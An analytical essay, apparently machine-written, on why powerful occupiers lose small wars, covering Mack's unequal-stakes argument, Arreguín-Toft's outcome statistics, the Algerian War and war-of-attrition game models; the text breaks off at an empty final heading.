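# Asymmetric resolve: why powerful occupiers lose small wars

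## The puzzle: strong powers that lose to weak opponents

An asymmetric conflict is a war in which one side has far greater military and economic resources than the other. The stronger side usually wins. Since 1945, however, several industrial powers have given up wars against opponents who could never have invaded them: the Netherlands in Indonesia, France in Indochina and Algeria, Britain in Cyprus and Aden, and the United States in Vietnam. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) did much to popularize the term. Its first detailed example is Indochina, the French colony that covered today's Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia.

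France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000 men. After 1946 the Vietminh, a communist-led nationalist movement, took up arms against the French. By 1954 France had nearly 200,000 men in the field, but it conceded defeat and withdrew. About 500,000 American troops later fought to preserve a non-communist state in the south of Vietnam, but they too had withdrawn by 1973.

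These figures show that the amount of force on the ground is a poor guide to the result once a good part of the population has taken up arms. It does not follow that large armies do worse than small ones. The 15,000 policed a population that was mostly not fighting, and the later armies were large because the resistance was. Mack compared this pattern with the colonial conquests of the late nineteenth century, when the same industrial powers had crushed resistance quickly with small forces.

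### Occupiers, insurgents and what each has at stake

An occupier is a power that holds territory by force against the will of a large part of its people. Insurgents are irregular fighters who resist an occupier or the government it supports, and an insurgency is their campaign. Many of them wage guerrilla warfare. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) defines this as organising part of a society to inflict losses on an adversary, using armed forces trained to avoid direct confrontation. Guerrillas ambush a supply column and disappear rather than defend a line or a city. The adversary loses soldiers and supplies, but Arreguín-Toft ranks the loss of time highest.

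A side's stake is how much it believes it would lose if the war ended badly for it. Its resolve is its willingness to keep bearing the burdens of the war in order to win. Arreguín-Toft uses "interest" and "resolve" interchangeably, saying that in practice they always rise and fall together. The distinction is still useful, because a government may believe it has a great deal to lose but find that its citizens will not bear the burdens of preventing that loss.

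Foreign rule also varies in how long the ruler means to stay. A military occupier intends to hold territory only until it has secured what it came for, such as a peace treaty or a friendly government. Colonial rule has no planned end, but the colony remains a separate possession. Annexation makes the territory part of the ruler's own state. All three can make a power an occupier in the sense above, since the test is whether a large part of the people rejects it. The differences affect the stake, because a power that always intended to leave gives up less by leaving early. Legal form is still a weak guide to the stake. France governed Algeria as a set of French departments, yet it left in 1962. In 1974 Portugal's new leader, General Spínola, was still insisting that the African colonies belonged to the Portuguese nation, but Portugal was out of Africa by the end of 1975.

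### How often the weak side wins

A list of famous defeats cannot tell anyone how common such defeats are. For that the usual source is Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, which grew out of the article. He worked mainly from the Correlates of War data, a standard academic list of wars since 1816, and added cases from two histories of guerrilla warfare. To qualify, a conflict had to cause about 1,000 battle deaths a year. His results by half-century are these:

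| Period | Number of wars | Strong side won | Weak side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The strong side won 71.5 per cent of 200 wars fought since 1800, but only about half of those fought after 1950.

"Strong" has a precise meaning here. Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the strong side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept only the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weak side's:

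½ × (population × armed forces of the strong side) ÷ (population × armed forces of the weak side) ≥ 5

In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The formula gives a ratio of roughly 49 to 1, or 53 to 1 with both sides' allies included.

Vietnam is far above the threshold, which is lower than it sounds. Because the formula multiplies two quantities, a country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers qualifies as strong (3.2 × 3.2 is about 10, and half of that is 5). The formula leaves out wealth and weapons. Arreguín-Toft concedes that national income might be the better measure, but the figures do not exist for the period before the 1920s. The formula counts all the forces a state had, whether or not it sent them, which suits the question of why states with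 so much in reserve stop fighting.

The coding of outcomes deserves more suspicion. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. There is a case for this, because insurgents who are still undefeated after ten years have often got much of what they wanted. But the rule raises the weak side's score. In whole wars, the right-hand column of the table is 4, 16, 15 and 22, and moving just one of those 22 wars to the other column would give the strong side the majority in the last period. The list printed with the 2001 article places the Korean War, which most people would call a draw, among the strong side's failures. It is therefore safer to say that the weak now win about half of these wars than that they win most of them. The trend depends less on the coding. With five of the 22 wars moved, the weak side's share after 1950 would still be about 40 per cent,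 nearly double its share in the later nineteenth century.

Timing can instead inflate the strong side's share of victories. The total of 200 apparently includes two wars that the table omits, in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001, and the percentages only work out if both count as victories for the strong side. That was reasonable for a book published in 2005, but in 2021 the United States withdrew from Afghanistan, and the Taliban, whom it had driven from power twenty years earlier, retook the country.

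A more serious limit for a study of occupiers is that many of these wars were not occupations. The 2001 list has 23 wars that began in 1950 or later and in which the stronger side failed. Six were fought between the regular armies of states (Korea, Kashmir in 1965, three Arab–Israeli wars, and the border fighting between China and Vietnam in the 1980s). Several more, such as Cuba and Eritrea, were revolts against a government in its own country. That leaves about ten in which a foreign power tried and failed to keep a territory or prop up a government there: France in Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria and Cameroon, Britain in Cyprus, Portugal in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, the United States in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Ten cases are enough to call for an explanation, but too few to settle which one is right by statistics alone. Mack made the same point in 1975 about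 his own sample, which covered a similar set of wars.

Other work finds the same decline in wars against insurgents specifically. According to *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth they became less and less likely to defeat them or even to avoid meeting some of their demands. Scholars disagree about the reason. *Rage Against the Machines* attributes the decline mainly to the mechanisation of armies after the First World War, which made it harder for soldiers to get information from local people. Arreguín-Toft argues that weak sides learned to respond to conventional attacks with guerrilla warfare. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects explanations based on the structure and doctrine of the strong side's forces, as well as those based on the insurgents' deadliness and motivation.

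Arreguín-Toft's answer does not fully explain his own numbers, so something besides the choice of strategy must have changed. Adrien Schu, a doctoral researcher who reviewed the book in a *Fiche de lecture* (reading note) for the French Ministry of Defence, looked only at wars in which both sides had used the same general approach, so that the weak side had no advantage from a mismatch. The weak side's share of victories in these wars still rose, from 7 per cent in 1800–1849 to 32 per cent in 1950–2003.

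Explaining why a much stronger state ever loses does not necessarily explain why strong states lose more often than they used to. The Vietnamese presumably had as much to lose from French rule in 1890 as in 1950, yet France held the country with 15,000 men in the earlier period and lost it with nearly 200,000 in the later one. If unequal stakes help explain the defeat, they must have combined with something that was missing earlier. The obvious candidate is a resistance able to survive long enough for the difference in stakes to affect the outcome.

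### Beaten, exhausted or unwilling

An occupier can lose a war by being beaten in the field, running out of the means to fight, or choosing to leave. The outcome table does not distinguish between these. A useful test is whether the occupier could have sent another army the following year.

An occupier beaten in the field could not send another army, or could send one only to lose it. Germany's occupation of Europe ended this way in 1944 and 1945, when the armies of other great powers defeated it. Insurgents fighting alone have rarely been able to inflict a comparable defeat. Mack points out that the insurgents in his cases could not invade the occupier's homeland, so even if they had destroyed its whole expeditionary force, it would still have had the material means to raise another.

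An occupier can lose a battle outright and still leave by choice, as France did in Indochina. In 1954 the Vietminh surrounded and destroyed a French garrison in a set-piece battle at Dien Bien Phu, and France gave up Indochina soon afterwards. But only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina took part. Mack argues that the battle destroyed the French government's political ability to mobilise more troops, while most of its army was still intact.

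Running out of means is harder to distinguish from choice, because governments decide how much of a country's wealth goes to a war. The clearest signs of exhaustion would be an empty treasury or a lack of men to call up. Mack finds neither in the wars he discusses, and the occupier in each mobilised only a fraction of its resources. At the height of the ground war in Vietnam, the American force there was roughly 0.25 per cent of the US population. A lack of money cannot explain the French decision of 1954 either, because the United States was paying most of the bill.

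The Dutch war in Indonesia, from 1945 to 1949, is a borderline case. The United States threatened to cut off the Netherlands' share of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War, unless the Dutch came to terms with the Indonesian nationalists. The Dutch badly needed the aid and could hardly ignore the threat. They had not exhausted their means when they settled, but an ally was credibly threatening to take some of them away. Mack treats such outside pressure as often important but impossible to generalise about, because it depends on the politics of the moment.

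The remaining case is an occupier that goes home even though it still has the soldiers, weapons and money to continue the war. "Chooses" is a slightly awkward word for this withdrawal. Mack writes that political leaders in such wars concede because they have no choice, and he means that opposition at home has ruled out the alternatives. The country as a political body makes the choice, and the leader who signs the agreement may well have wanted to fight on.

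Mack's explanation applies to this last kind of ending. He argues that the occupied have more at stake than the occupier and so put up with more loss, until politics in the occupier's own country forces a withdrawal. The explanation does not cover an army that collapses in battle. It would also fail in any case where the occupier had nothing left to send, so it depends heavily on the evidence about reserves and mobilisation.

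## Unequal stakes and the loss of political will at home

The insurgents in the wars Mack studied could not invade the occupier's country, so the occupier could lose and still survive as a state. The people it ruled, however, already had a foreign army in their towns. Mack therefore calls the war total for the insurgents and limited for the occupier. A society can put almost all its men and money into winning a total war, but a government fighting a limited one cannot get political agreement to do that. At first it does not try, because it expects its much stronger army to win easily.

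Mack admits that this is crude, and "total" does overstate what most occupied people face, since losing usually means living under foreign rule. Mack notes that in German-occupied Europe, most people thought giving in was better than resisting until Germany began to lose the war. An occupation gives people a common enemy, but they unite against it only if they already see themselves as one group and believe resistance has some chance. Mack thinks insurgent leaders created that belief by teaching their followers to expect victory in a long war. Social pressure and the leaders' punishments then kept doubters in line. He mentions Malaya as an exception, because a deep division there separated the Chinese insurgents from the Malays.

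The occupier's population faces no such threat to unite it. Britain suspended elections and formed a coalition government during the Second World War, whereas Americans became more divided over Vietnam as the war grew. Mack says the war split the occupier's country in every case where the insurgents won. This evidence would be stronger if he had compared those cases with long wars that the occupier won, but he discusses hardly any.

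### How losses become division

When a country is fighting for its survival, nobody seriously argues about whether the army should come before welfare. In a limited war, the ministers and generals who want more for the army have to compete with everyone else who wants something from the state. A quick victory ends the competition before it does much harm. If the war drags on, the army needs more every year even though it has made little progress.

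Mack divides the costs of such a war into direct costs, which are soldiers killed and equipment destroyed, and indirect costs, which are psychological and political. He argues that direct costs matter strategically only when they lead to indirect ones. To replace its losses and enlarge its army, the government raises taxes or introduces conscription, and prices rise. People would accept this if an enemy were about to invade, but in a small war they start to ask what they are getting for it. Some keep supporting the war out of conviction or because, like arms manufacturers, they make money from it. Others organise against it. Their quarrel then becomes another cost, because it uses up time and goodwill that the government needs for the rest of its programme.

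Mack thinks that power shifts from the factions that want to continue the war to the factions that want to stop it. A government can therefore lose its ability to fight while many of its citizens, and perhaps most of its ministers, still support the war. This differs slightly from war-weariness, because Mack does not think that the whole public tires at the same rate or that leaders gradually come to see the war as wrong.

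Soldiers also ask what they are risking their lives for. Mack contrasts the American army of the Second World War, which fought well, with the one in Vietnam, which in the war's last years suffered mutinies, widespread drug addiction, desertion and the murder of officers who sent men on dangerous patrols. Some senior officers wanted to withdraw before morale collapsed completely. Mack says that any explanation must consider the type of war. He is probably right, but these problems were worst when the United States was already pulling out, and few soldiers will take risks in a war that their government is leaving.

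Unequal stakes also increase moral criticism of a war. Mack argues that people tolerate brutal methods more readily when they think their own survival is at stake, and that a weak enemy attracts sympathy as the underdog. He contrasts the years of protest over napalm and defoliants in Vietnam with the fire-bombing of Dresden, which he claims caused no moral outrage in Britain. He exaggerates, since Bishop George Bell had condemned the bombing of German cities in the House of Lords in 1944. But critics like Bell never came close to changing British policy.

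An occupier cannot easily escape these pressures by changing the size of its army. If it spreads its troops out to control territory, each post is weak enough for guerrillas to attack, but concentrating them leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops would solve this military problem, but the added conscription, spending and deaths would increase opposition at home. Withdrawing some troops would calm the opposition but weaken the military position. The insurgents can exploit this by provoking the occupier into escalating, a pattern Mack finds in Indochina, Algeria, Portuguese Africa and Vietnam.

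Governments accuse anti-war movements of helping the enemy, and the movements reject the charge with contempt. Mack thinks the charge is factually correct, whatever the protesters want, because their opposition limits how much force the government can use.

### Winning by not losing

Mack credits parts of this argument to earlier writers, including E. L. Katzenbach, who in 1962 described the strategic thinking of Mao Tse-tung, the Chinese communist leader. According to Katzenbach, Mao believed that countries with legislatures could not withstand a war of attrition, either financially or, in the long run, psychologically. Competition between parties made a long war politically suicidal. Mao therefore planned a war that would be as cheap as possible for him and as expensive as possible for his enemy. Mack accepts most of this but doubts that legislatures are essential, because he expects a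 dictatorship's ruling elite to quarrel over a long war in the same way.

Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor who had just agreed to become President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in *The Vietnam Negotiations* (1969) that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose," while a conventional army loses if it does not win. He reasoned that the South Vietnamese government had to show villagers it could protect them, probably well over 90 per cent of the time. The guerrillas had only to stop the government from establishing its authority, and one assassination could shake a district's confidence for months. They also had to keep just enough forces to dominate the population after the Americans tired of the war.

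Kissinger also saw that the stakes were unequal. American commanders hoped to inflict more losses than North Vietnam would accept. But Americans, fighting thousands of miles from home, proved willing to accept far fewer losses than North Vietnam would on Vietnamese soil. He wrote that counting the dead on each side was therefore irrelevant, even when the count was accurate.

Kissinger and Mack disagree about how much a better strategy could have achieved. Kissinger blamed a mistaken concept of the war, which had led the army to chase enemy units through almost empty country instead of protecting the population. Mack accepts that generals make mistakes, but he says the structure of the conflict causes political attrition, the wearing down of a government's ability to keep fighting. If he is right, a better general can delay the result but cannot change it without defeating the insurgents.

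Kissinger's maxim also assumes that the occupier will eventually give up. If the occupier is content to fight for a hundred years, insurgents who survive for twenty have only prolonged the war. Mack therefore adds that insurgents must keep imposing costs as well as survive, and that the occupier's public must be able to see that the insurgents are undefeated.

### Algeria, 1954–1962

Algeria is the clearest case of an occupier that won the fighting and gave up anyway. A few days after the rebellion began in 1954, the interior minister, François Mitterrand, declared that in Algeria "the only negotiation is war". The rebel National Liberation Front (FLN) was still a small group of militants. Mack argues that French repression then turned the mass of Algerians against France, which the FLN had been unable to do itself. As the revolt spread, France sent more men, eventually 400,000. It also offered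 some of the political changes that the rebels had first asked for, but by then they were asking for much more.

In the Battle of Algiers in 1957, General Massu's troops destroyed the FLN's organisation in the city, torturing prisoners on a large scale to do it. The FLN never recovered the military initiative. Mack nevertheless writes that France gave up the struggle within four years, which fits if the opening of formal peace talks in 1961 counts as the concession. The final agreement, in March 1962, gave the rebels everything they had first demanded in 1954 and some things they had not thought of then.

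In August 1958, less than a year after the victory in Algiers, more of the French already thought that Algeria would have to be given independence (41 per cent) than were against it (36 per cent), according to the polling firm Ifop's (2018) review of its own surveys. Ifop reports that about three quarters favoured negotiating with the FLN by April 1961, and that 90.7 per cent of valid votes in the 1962 referendum approved the agreement.

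These figures do not show why people changed their minds. Mack says the main cause was the war's toll on the French themselves, most of whom had no more sympathy for the FLN than most Americans had for the Vietnamese communists. He also says torture played an important part in starting opposition to the war. These claims can both be true if torture turned a minority into active opponents while the war's toll gradually weakened everyone else's support, but polls on independence cannot separate the two effects.

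The Algerian case does fit his view that political will fails at home, even when the army is ready to fight on. In April 1961, French generals in Algiers rebelled against the government to stop it from giving up Algeria. By then, support in France for negotiation was higher than it had ever been. The French army's last task in Algeria was to hunt down the terrorists of the OAS, an underground organisation of diehard settlers whose cause the army had once taken up.

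The Algerian War fits less well with Mack's claim that leaders concede because they have no choice. Charles de Gaulle came to power in the crisis of May 1958, and a poll that August found the public still divided, 41 to 36. That margin was too narrow to force him to concede. He seems to have had some freedom to decide when to negotiate and how much to offer, and to have used the growing majority for peace to defeat those who wanted to continue the war. Public opinion made the war steadily harder to continue, but de Gaulle still had to confront his own army to end it.

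### Is resolve only another name for winning?

A careless version of this theory is circular, so it cannot be proved wrong. For example, someone might argue that the United States must have been less resolved than North Vietnam because it lost, and then use that lack of resolve to explain the loss. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer uses this example in *Resolve in International Politics* (2016) to criticise his own field. Scholars cannot observe resolve directly, so they infer it from the outcome they want to explain. He objects that nobody can tell by this method whether resolve had an effect in such cases, though he does not claim that it had none.

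Kertzer defines resolve as firmness of purpose, or how far someone sticks to an intention despite the temptation to back down, much like willpower in private life. Resolve is therefore different from both what a side wants and its power to get it. In his theory, resolve comes from the stakes of the situation combined with the traits of the people in it, such as patience, attitude to risk, concern for honour and self-control.

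Kertzer can therefore measure the ingredients of resolve before anyone has won or lost. He ran a laboratory experiment and a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans, asking about military interventions. He varied the situation and separately measured people's traits in nonpolitical matters. He then studied military interventions by great powers between 1946 and 2003, again measuring situations and traits separately and estimating how they combined. In a talk titled *Resolve in international politics*, Kertzer (2019) concluded that resolve still matters when measured independently of the outcome.

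That answers the most damaging form of the objection, but Kertzer's results only partly support Mack. Kertzer also found that traits were especially important, so two countries in the same structural position may behave quite differently, depending on their leaders and citizens. Kertzer contrasts the British, who persisted in Malaya, with the United States, which left Somalia soon after its losses there in 1993. Mack's argument can account for such differences only as variations in how soon the opposition at home prevails.

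Mack has his own reply to the charge of circularity. He infers the stakes from who can invade whom, which anyone can know before the war starts. He also specifies the steps he expects during the war: rising costs, then organised opposition, then a government that cannot get more troops. Historians can look for each step, and would find most of them in Algeria. If an occupier withdrew without any serious division at home, that would count against the theory.

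The argument from unequal stakes is less useful for predicting whether or when an occupier will leave. Mack ended his article with forecasts for Portugal's African colonies and for Northern Ireland, where the Irish Republican Army (IRA) was fighting to end British rule. He wrote that in both cases the only question left was when and how the metropolitan power would withdraw. He was right about Portugal, although its new leader had by then admitted that the wars were unwinnable, but wrong about Northern Ireland. Mack's conditions seemed to be in place there, since the IRA was undefeated and able to escalate, and campaigns for withdrawal were gaining support in England. Yet Britain ended its military operation only in 2007, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom.

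Britain may have had more at stake than it seemed, or its losses may never have been high enough. But Kertzer warns against explanations found after the event. To avoid that problem, either one would need evidence from 1974 that would have supported it then.

### Stakes that strong states talk themselves into

Arreguín-Toft disputes the first step of Mack's argument, which he reads as the claim that the greater a state's advantage in power, the less interest it has in winning. He objects that strong states often behave as if their survival depended on a distant war. A state that thinks of itself as the leader of the free world may decide that it would lose that position if it let an ally fall. Domino reasoning has a similar effect because it links a series of small interests, so that losing the first seems to threaten all the others.

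Britain fought two small Boer republics in South Africa from 1899 to 1902 to protect interests elsewhere. The British government believed that the empire depended on India. To protect India, it needed the sea route around the Cape of Good Hope, and to protect that route, it needed Cape Colony. To keep Cape Colony, it felt obliged to fight the inland republics, which it would not have considered vital on their own.

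A government can also create a stake by going to war. Kissinger conceded that officials had not properly analysed Vietnam's importance in 1961 and 1962. By 1969, he argued, this no longer mattered, because sending 500,000 Americans had settled the question of its importance. He reasoned that allies all over the world relied on American promises and would draw their own conclusions if the United States broke this one. On this reasoning, the stake rises with every soldier sent, so escalation makes it harder to leave. Mack expects escalation to make it harder to stay. Both effects are plausible, since the first works through a president's concern about allies and the second through parents' concern for their conscripted sons.

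Political scientists disagree about whether a reputation for resolve is worth this much. In *When the world's at stake*, on War on the Rocks, a critic points out that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, believed the United States would carry out its threat against him and resisted anyway. The critic also questions whether Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who argue that reputation matters a great deal, have actually measured it. Still, a government that believes its reputation is at stake will fight to protect it, even if reputation matters less than the government thinks.

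Mack had anticipated much of this. He expected governments to say that vital interests and national prestige were at risk, and he thought it immaterial whether they were right. In his view, the long-run outcome depends on what the war's domestic opponents believe is at stake and how much political influence they have. He also stated that stronger interests would produce stronger resistance to withdrawal. His argument does not need the sliding scale that Arreguín-Toft attributes to him, because once the insurgents are unable to invade, the occupier's survival is safe, and doubling its power does not make it any safer.

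The reply is good, but if the result depends on what people believe is at stake, researchers can't infer the stakes from the balance of power alone. They have to find out what the public and the elite think, which brings back the problem of measurement. This reduces Mack's first step to a claim about how durable the two kinds of stake are. A government has to keep persuading its citizens that a distant country is vital, and they can change their minds with little consequence to themselves, while people under occupation experience it directly and need no persuading.

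### Short wars and the change after 1945

Arreguín-Toft also objects that unequal stakes do not explain why some of these wars last long enough for political attrition to work and others end within weeks. Mack's answer is that guerrilla warfare prolongs them. Arreguín-Toft responds that weak sides do not always use it, and that some of those that do are quickly beaten.

This is a fair account of what the theory leaves out, but Mack left it out deliberately. He assumed that the insurgents had not lost and asked how they then won. He argued that if insurgents can avoid destruction and keep inflicting losses, opposition in the occupier's country will grow. Soviet troops crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 too quickly for this process to begin. Why some insurgents survive needs a separate explanation.

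The last objection is that unequal stakes alone cannot explain why weak sides came to win more often. Mack's argument can fit this trend if early resistance rarely lasted long enough to erode political will at home. He cites two early cases in support, the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916 to 1922. Most colonial wars of that era met little opposition at home, but in these two the resistance was long and bitter, and each produced an anti-war movement in Britain. Britain gave up most of Ireland, but it defeated the Boers and annexed both their republics, so a long war and a divided public do not always make the stronger side lose.

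Occupiers may also have become less able to destroy a population that resisted them. French forces had exterminated whole groups of people during the conquest of Algeria in the nineteenth century. According to *Guerre française en Algérie*, an article in the journal *Insaniyat*, they could no longer do this after the defeat of fascism, and people abroad now saw each resister they killed as a patriot who had died rather than be French. France still used torture and camps, but it had to try to control a population it could not destroy. That made a long war more likely, which gave the difference in stakes more time to take effect.

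## A simple model of who gives up first

Simple arithmetic can show how a difference in stakes might decide a war that neither army wins. The model comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, studied contests in which two animals display at each other without fighting, and the one that continues longer takes the territory. Both spend time and energy until one gives way, so the winner spends as much as the loser. Economists have since applied this game, the war of attrition, to strikes and price wars, and political scientists to real wars. *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017), for example, adds a third party that can join either side.

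Suppose an occupier values victory at 60 and suffers losses of 12 a year, while the insurgents value victory at 300 and suffer losses of 20 a year. The occupier could fight for five years before its losses equaled the value of victory (60 ÷ 12), and the insurgents could fight for fifteen (300 ÷ 20). The insurgents lose more each year but can still outlast the occupier, which is a simple version of Mack's argument.

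These invented numbers put lives, money and political trouble on a single scale. Maynard Smith considered this a major difficulty in applying game theory to people, whereas biologists can measure everything in an animal contest by its effect on reproduction. The difficulty is smaller when we only want to know which side can last longer. A side's tolerance depends only on the ratio of its own stake to its own costs, so we don't have to compare a French death with an Algerian one.

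### Why the occupier fights at all

If the occupier knew that the insurgents would hold out for fifteen years, it would leave at once and save the 60 rather than fight for five years and then leave. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004), a set of lecture notes, makes the general point that a player who is certain to drop out later does better to drop out at the beginning. A tolerance of five years is therefore the longest the occupier would be willing to fight for victory, not a prediction of how long it will fight.

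The occupier fights because it does not know how determined its opponents are. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the insurgents will give up after two years, and a 30 per cent chance that they will last for fifteen. Two years of war cost 24. The expected gain is 70 per cent of 60, or 42, so the war looks worth fighting. If the insurgents are still fighting after two years, the occupier knows that they will last for fifteen. Outlasting them would take another thirteen years and cost 156, for a prize worth 60, so it leaves.

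The occupier has then lost 24 and gained nothing, but its decision to fight was sensible given what it knew. At these stakes, the war would have been worth fighting at any chance of success above 40 per cent (24 ÷ 60). Such an occupier could lose more than half of its wars without miscalculating. The roughly even record of strong states since 1950 therefore does not prove that governments misjudged their opponents, though many probably did if Mack is right that they expected to win easily.

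### Losses already suffered

When the two years are up, the 24 is gone whether the occupier stays or leaves, so it should not affect the choice. Economists call such a loss a sunk cost. Someone in the government will still say that the country has sacrificed too much to leave now.

The opposite argument, that the country has already spent enough, fails for the same reason. Suppose the occupier has fought for six years at a total cost of 72, more than the 60 that victory is worth, when it learns that the insurgents will collapse within a year. It should stay for the last year, at a further cost of 12, because it would end up 24 worse off than if it had never fought (84 in costs against a gain of 60), whereas leaving would make it 72 worse off.

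Governments often count past losses anyway. A president who withdraws has to face families who believe their sons died for nothing. If he fights on, he may still be able to tell them the deaths served a purpose. Staying can then be better for him even when it is worse for the country.

Some appeals to past sacrifice are sounder than this. Kissinger's argument about American promises concerned the effects of a future withdrawal from Vietnam. If he was right, sending the troops had raised the value of winning, say from 60 to 80, and the government should have counted that increase but not the soldiers it had already lost.

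Past losses are also evidence about the years ahead. If six years of war have brought no result, a seventh may not either. The growing opposition that Mack describes is reasonable in this model if people read the casualty lists this way. Insurgents also have their dead to honour, and if both sides treat their losses as a reason to go on, the war lasts longer without an obvious advantage to either.

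### The stay condition

At the start of each year, the occupier can ask whether one more year is worth the cost. Let b be the benefit of holding the territory for that year, such as taxes, minerals or the use of a naval base. Let k be the chance that the resistance ends during the year, v the value of ending it, and c the cost of the year. Staying brings b for certain and v with probability k, so the occupier stays while

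b + kv > c

This stay condition is a simplified illustration, and probably no cabinet has calculated it. With b = 0, v = 60 and c = 12, the occupier leaves once k falls below 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of 60 is 12. The insurgents can use the same rule, with k as the chance that the occupier leaves that year. They carry on while k is above 6.7 per cent (20 ÷ 300), so they can keep fighting with a much lower chance of success than the occupier needs.

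The value v has to include every difference between winning and leaving that matters to the occupier, such as any humiliation from withdrawing. The rule also covers only one year at a time. That does no harm if k stays the same or falls, but it can mislead if the occupier's chances are about to improve. In the earlier example, nobody expected the insurgents to give up in the first year, so under the rule the occupier would have left, even though the two-year plan offered an expected 42 for a cost of 24. For the same reason, a general may be right to ask for more time when his new troops are not ready.

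The domestic opposition Mack describes raises c, and each year that the insurgents survive tends to lower k. A benefit from holding the territory, b, offsets both effects. If b rises from 0 to 5, the occupier stays until k falls below about 12 per cent. If b rises above 12, it stays even when k is zero. Insurgents facing such a ruler, human or artificial, have to raise its costs or reduce what it gets from the territory, because surviving is not enough to make it leave.

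### Why the side with more at stake may quit sooner

In one standard solution of the game, the insurgents give up first even though they have the higher tolerance. Suppose that both sides know all the numbers. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) works out all the equilibria for a general version of the game. In some of them, one side gives up at once because it expects the other never to quit. That side can be the insurgents, despite their greater stake. Since they submit immediately, the occupier never has to carry out its threat to stay forever.

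The model also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides fight and each quits at a random time. A side will quit at random only if quitting now is as good as waiting a little longer. The occupier loses 12 from another year of fighting and gains 60 from victory, so the insurgents must quit at a rate of 20 per cent a year (12 ÷ 60). The insurgents lose 20 from another year and gain 300 from victory, so the occupier must quit at a rate of 6.7 per cent a year (20 ÷ 300).

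| | Occupier | Insurgents |
|---|---|---|
| Value of victory | 60 | 300 |
| Cost per year | 12 | 20 |
| Tolerance | 5 years | 15 years |
| Rate of quitting per year | 6.7% | 20% |
| Chance of winning | 75% | 25% |

The insurgents quit three times as fast as the occupier and lose three wars out of four, because each side's rate of quitting depends on its opponent's stake and costs, not its own. Insurgents with 300 to gain will prefer to wait unless the occupier is very unlikely to leave, so in equilibrium the occupier must be slow to leave. If the insurgents' stake doubled to 600, they would still quit at 20 per cent a year, but the occupier's rate would fall to 3.3 per cent. The insurgents' chance of winning would therefore drop from 25 to 14 per cent.

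Maynard Smith had also found that, oddly, neither side gains anything on average in this equilibrium. Quitting at once is worth nothing, and every other plan must be worth the same on average.

Few theorists take the mixed equilibrium as a prediction when the sides are unequal. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls its choice of winner implausible, and Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls it quirky. A stronger reason to reject the equilibrium is that it needs both sides to be exactly indifferent between fighting and leaving. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, show that it disappears if the payoffs during the war vary randomly and the two sides get different payoffs from quitting, even if the variation and the difference are both small.

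### How uncertainty repairs the result

In a real war, each side knows its own stake much better than its opponent's. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, study a game in which each side knows only its own. Each side plans when it will quit, with a later date the more it values the prize, so neither has to quit at random. An opponent that is still fighting late in the war probably has a high stake, because one with a low stake would already have quit.

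This restores the link between a side's stake and its own persistence, but it does not settle which side wins. Nalebuff and Riley found a range of equilibria, including some in which one side is very aggressive and the other nearly always gives way early, even though neither is more likely to have the higher stake. They suggested adding a small chance that an animal, once in a fight, becomes enraged and never gives in, which leaves only one equilibrium. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, argue that this remedy works only if there is an upper limit to what the prize could be worth. They also credit Myatt with a more general result, so the exact condition seems unsettled.

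Levin analyses a simpler version in which the stakes are known but each side might be the kind that never quits. If each side in the example has a 1 per cent chance of being that kind, his formula gives a 95 per cent probability that the occupier leaves at the very start. In this version, the side with more at stake nearly always wins.

The reason is that the longer a side stays, the more likely it looks to be the never-quitting kind. The insurgents would otherwise quit at 20 per cent a year, so the occupier would need 23 years to become certain that they never will. The occupier would quit at only 6.7 per cent a year, so the insurgents would need 69 years to become equally certain that it never will. But both sides must reach certainty at the same time. If the occupier were sure to lose hope and leave in year 23, insurgents who had planned to quit in year 22 would wait for it to go.

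The occupier can catch up only if it is very likely to leave at the outset. If it stays, the insurgents' estimate of the chance that it will never leave jumps from 1 per cent to about 22 per cent, and each side becomes certain in year 23 that the other will never quit. Surprisingly, the occupier is more likely to leave at once when never-quitters are rarer. It does so with probability 78 per cent if each side has a 10 per cent chance of being a never-quitter, and 99 per cent if that chance is 0.1 per cent.

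This repair changes only the opening of the war. If the occupier stays, the two sides quit at the same perverse rates as before. The model also predicts hardly any long wars, although real occupiers often fight for years. Myatt similarly concludes that the war of attrition cannot by itself explain why concessions take so long, because in his version the side that looks weaker beforehand almost always leaves at once, even if its true stake is higher.

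In Gieczewski's model, the costs of fighting change unpredictably during the war, and both sides can see the changes. Each side surrenders when conditions become bad enough for it, and until one does, both fight on in the hope that conditions will improve. The model therefore produces both long wars and a sensible winner, since a side's chance of winning rises with its stake and falls with its costs. It is closer to the wars Mack described, in which opposition at home worsened the occupier's position over several years.

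### The committed player

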